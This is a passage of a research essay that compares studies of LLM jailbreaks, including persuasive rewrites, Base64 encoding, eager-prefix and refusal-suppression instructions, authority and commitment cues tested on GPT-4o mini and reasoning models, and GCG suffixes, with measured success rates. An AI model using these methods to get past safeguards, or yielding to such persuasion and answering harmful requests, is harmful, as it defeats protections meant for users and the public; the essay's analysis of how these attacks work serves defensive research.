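Persuasive rewrites survived character noise on all three models that Zeng and colleagues tested, but retokenization cut their success rate on Llama 2 from 92% to 24%. If Llama 2 couldn't understand the broken-up words, this exception doesn't weaken the argument, because the defense destroyed meaning as well as token boundaries. But this explanation needs evidence that Llama 2 failed to understand the prompts. Without it, the conclusion that meaning matters can't be tested, because any successful attack would count as support and any failed one could be attributed to lost comprehension.

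In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) show how to measure the difference. They tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 and labelled the replies by hand as on-topic answers, refusals or unclear. A reply could be unclear because the model had not understood the prompt, so they also sent a harmless request in each format to check that the model could follow the format.

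One method encodes the request in Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests and refused 66%. GPT-3.5 answered 3% and refused 6%, and the other 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't read the prompt, but the attack success rate alone would make it look much safer than GPT-4. Labeling Llama 2's replies the same way would show whether it refused the retokenized requests or failed to understand them.

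### What a summary removes

The tuned summarizer reduced the success of persuasive rewrites on GPT-3.5 by 90 percentage points. This seems to show that the rewrites depend on rhetoric, but some of the effect may come from changing wording that the attacker had selected because it worked. Paraphrasing kept the argument and still reduced their success by 36 points.

The summarizer also changes the request. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the persuasive prompt contains a request for a general account of the science behind a dangerous device, and the paraphrase keeps that limit. The tuned summary contains a request for how to make the device instead. GPT-4 refused this version, but that could be because the summary dropped the persuasive argument, because its request was blunter, or both.

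Two further tests would separate these effects, one that adds the argument to the blunt request and one that removes it from the mild request. Zeng and colleagues report neither. Their system prompt does not isolate the argument either, because it leaves the argument and the request in place and reminds the model of right and wrong as well as telling it to resist persuasion.

### A narrower conclusion

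On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most successful persuasive rewrites do not depend on an exact sequence of characters or tokens. They depend on something that noise usually preserves and a tuned summary removes. The evidence does not establish whether this is the persuasive argument itself, the mild wording, the tone or the surrounding context.

The cases imply that the weakness lies in how the model judges the request or decides whether to comply, after it has recognized the words. Internal measurements of Llama 2 suggest that either step can fail, because the model represented some successful persuasive prompts as harmless and others as harmful. Understanding a persuasive prompt does not by itself make a model comply. Claude 2 could presumably understand the prompts that Zeng and colleagues sent it, but none of them worked.

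### Four possible mechanisms

A persuasive rewrite may succeed because safety training did not cover its wording. It may also strengthen the model's tendency to help until that outweighs its tendency to refuse. The model may have learned from human text to yield to persuasion. Or the rewrite may succeed because it is a milder or more ambiguous request than the original. The table shows the expected results of the two missing tests under each explanation.

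| Explanation | Mild request, no argument | Argument added to the blunt request |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training did not cover the wording | Works if the wording is unfamiliar | Works no better than other unfamiliar text |
| Helpfulness outweighs refusal | Works if refusing would seem unhelpful | Works if it makes helping seem more valuable |
| The model learned to yield to persuasion | Has little effect | Works, especially with cues that influence people |
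| The rewrite asks for something milder | Works | Has little effect |

### Gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues proposed the coverage explanation and called it mismatched generalization, in which a model can understand and answer some prompts that it never learned to refuse. Prompts encoded in Base64 are an extreme example. Wei and colleagues also include prompts that replace a sensitive word with a synonym, which are closer to persuasive rewrites.

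Consistent with this explanation, Zeng and colleagues found that persuasive rewrites of requests about fraud and illegal activity succeeded more often than rewrites of requests about hate, harassment and violence. They suggest the second group was easier to train against because clear guidelines on toxic language already existed. But each category contained only three requests, and the categories differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about training.

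If the problem is gaps in safety training, broader training should help, although a model may learn to refuse a style of prompt rather than harmful requests. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude 1.3 refused every role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format. At least one of 28 attack methods still worked for each of their 32 main harmful requests. Claude 2 resisted persuasive rewrites, and testing it on harmless persuasive requests could show whether it was responding to the harm or the style.

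### Competition between helping and refusing

Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for cases where a prompt sets a model's training to predict text and follow instructions against its training to refuse. In one test, they told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an eager phrase that a refusal would rarely follow in ordinary text. This worked on 22% of the 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when they replaced the phrase with "Hello!"

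Another test used rules that excluded common ways of refusing. The rules worked on 25% of the requests to GPT-4, and reversing them reduced the rate to zero. The differences in the two tests are only five and eight requests, but they suggest that the content of the added instructions matters, not just the presence of extra text.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models would not solve the problem. Safety training often penalizes a model for moving too far from its original behavior, so the conflict between safety and that behavior is part of what the model learns. Larger models also gain abilities that safety training may not cover, as GPT-4's ability to read Base64 shows.

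These tests used direct instructions, not persuasion. Later work applies the idea more widely. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies phrases such as "for educational purposes" as competing objectives, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) does the same for harmful requests that look like educational questions. This classification is reasonable, but an educational framing could also work because safety training included too few examples of it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for both mechanisms is indirect because they could not inspect the commercial models.

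### A controlled experiment on persuasion

The best evidence that persuasion itself matters comes from experiments that keep the request fixed. In *Call Me A Jerk*, which Cialdini co-authored, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested his seven principles of influence on GPT-4o mini. They asked the model either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to synthesize lidocaine, a regulated anesthetic. Each persuasive prompt had a control intended to match its length, tone and context.

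In the authority test, for example, the user says that someone has assured them the model will help. This person is Jim Smith, who knows nothing about AI, in the control, and Andrew Ng, a world-famous AI developer, in the persuasive version. Both versions end with the same request. Meincke and colleagues ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and version, or 28,000 in all. GPT-4o mini also judged whether its own replies had complied.

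Persuasion raised the average compliance rate from 33.3% to 72.0%. The table gives the rates for the control first, then for the persuasive version.

| Principle | Insult | Lidocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% |
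| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% |

The request is the same in both versions, so a milder request cannot explain these differences. The authority control describes the adviser as ignorant, which might itself lower compliance, so the bare request used as the control for commitment provides a neutral comparison. Citing the famous expert raised compliance well above that level too, from 18.8% to 72.4% for the insult and from 0.7% to 95.2% for lidocaine.

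The commitment result is harder to interpret. In the persuasive version, the model first agrees to a smaller request, such as calling the user a bozo, and then receives the main one. It may comply to stay consistent, as a person might, or it may continue the pattern of the previous exchange. The control has no previous exchange, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The controls also show that compliance depends heavily on wording that is not meant to persuade. For the same question about lidocaine, the rate ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the seven controls, a much larger difference than the average effect of persuasion on that request, which was 38 percentage points. The highest rate came from a prompt that praised human beings before introducing a chemistry question, which left almost no room for praise of the model to raise compliance further. This range suggests that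 small changes in context can move a request outside the situations in which GPT-4o mini reliably refused.

The effect was smaller in wider tests. After Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, persuasion raised compliance by an average of 28 points. They then repeated the experiment on the larger GPT-4o, with 49 combinations of request and principle. In 22 of these, the model always complied with the control or never complied with either version. Among the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. If persuasion made no difference in the other 22, the average increase over all 49 was about six points.

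### A replication on reasoning models

A larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning enabled, in 126,000 conversations that requested help with synthesizing six regulated substances. Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant for 19.

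Some of the new controls isolate the persuasive cue better than the 2025 versions. In the authority test, both prompts describe a scene with Marie Curie and a stranger, and only the person who asks the question changes. Compliance rose from 25% with the stranger to 35% with Curie. Commitment again had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, but its persuasive version again added an earlier exchange. The average increase for the other principles was about 12 percentage points.

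Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller overall effect partly to the easier insult request in their first study. The insult request cannot explain much of the difference, because persuasion had raised compliance with the lidocaine request by almost as much. Differences in the models, substances and prompts are more likely reasons.

The six substances came from a group for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the results may not apply to requests that models refuse firmly. The study also did not test the same models with reasoning switched off, so it shows that persuasion can work on a model that reasons first, but not how much the reasoning helps. In some cases, the models identified the tactic in their reasoning, as in "The user is trying to butter me up."

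### What the evidence favors

These experiments show that social cues can increase compliance, but not where the tendency comes from. Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly, but they suggest that models learn from human text in which people defer to experts and return favors, and that human feedback then rewards polite and cooperative replies. The feedback explanation is close to Wei and colleagues' idea that helpfulness competes with refusal.

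Zeng and colleagues also suggest that models learn to respond to persuasion from their training text, noting that the word "persuasion" appears more than 1.5 million times in C4, a large collection of web pages. This is poor evidence, because a text can use the word without persuading anyone, and most persuasive text doesn't use it. A better test would apply Meincke and colleagues' paired prompts to a model before and after it is trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If the tendency comes from human text, an expert's endorsement should make the model more likely to agree even before that training.

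Differences between models also complicate this explanation. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam found that each model had its own "persuasive fingerprint", meaning different principles worked best on different models. Models learn from broadly similar human text, so one might expect them to respond more similarly. Later stages of training, or the wording of each prompt, probably account for some of the variation.

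It is also uncertain whether larger models are easier to persuade. Zeng and colleagues argue that they may be, because a more capable model understands persuasion better. After three passes through the 40 techniques, their attack succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-4 and 86% of those to GPT-3.5, a difference of one request. In Meincke and colleagues' first study, GPT-4o was much less responsive than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

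Persuasion seems to explain part of the success of Zeng and colleagues' rewrites, since Meincke and colleagues found that it had an effect even when the request stayed the same. Milder requests and gaps in safety training are likely to explain another part. The large differences between controls and the gap between the tuned and untuned summarizers support this. A milder request can still lead to a harmful answer. Zeng and colleagues' judge compared each answer with the original harmful request and counted only the highest score as a success. Because their rewrites changed both the argument and the request, their results do not show how much each contributed.

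### Whether every jailbreak is persuasion

Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks, including gibberish suffixes, may be forms of persuasion. Their main evidence is that the system prompt against persuasion also stopped GCG on GPT-3.5. On Llama 2, it reduced GCG's success from 16% to 4%.

The summarizers give some support to the simpler explanation that any added text can break a brittle suffix, because they stopped most GCG attacks on GPT-3.5 without an instruction to resist persuasion. But a summarizer rewrites the suffix, while a system prompt changes only the text before it. GCG suffixes seem to keep working after some changes of context. The ones that worked on GPT-3.5 were optimized on open models, and other research found that many suffixes work on requests they were not optimized for.

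The system prompt's moral reminder may also have caused the fall to zero. Zeng and colleagues do not report separate results for that reminder or for an unrelated system prompt, so the fall is not evidence for persuasion over either alternative.

Paraphrasing is a better test because it changes a message's wording but keeps its content, so a persuasive message should keep much of its force. Persuasive rewrites often still worked after paraphrasing, whereas paraphrased GCG prompts on Vicuna did no better than harmful requests with no suffix. Paraphrasers often turn the suffixes into readable instructions about tone or format, so the suffixes do carry some content, but it was rarely enough to jailbreak the model.

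Measurements inside models also suggest that successful suffixes usually weaken refusal but leave the signal that a request is harmful in place, while persuasive rewrites more often weaken the harm signal itself. The two attacks can therefore produce the same failure to refuse in different ways. Defining persuasion as any input that makes a model more likely to comply would include every jailbreak, and would not explain why changing a few characters stops suffix attacks but leaves persuasive rewrites largely intact.
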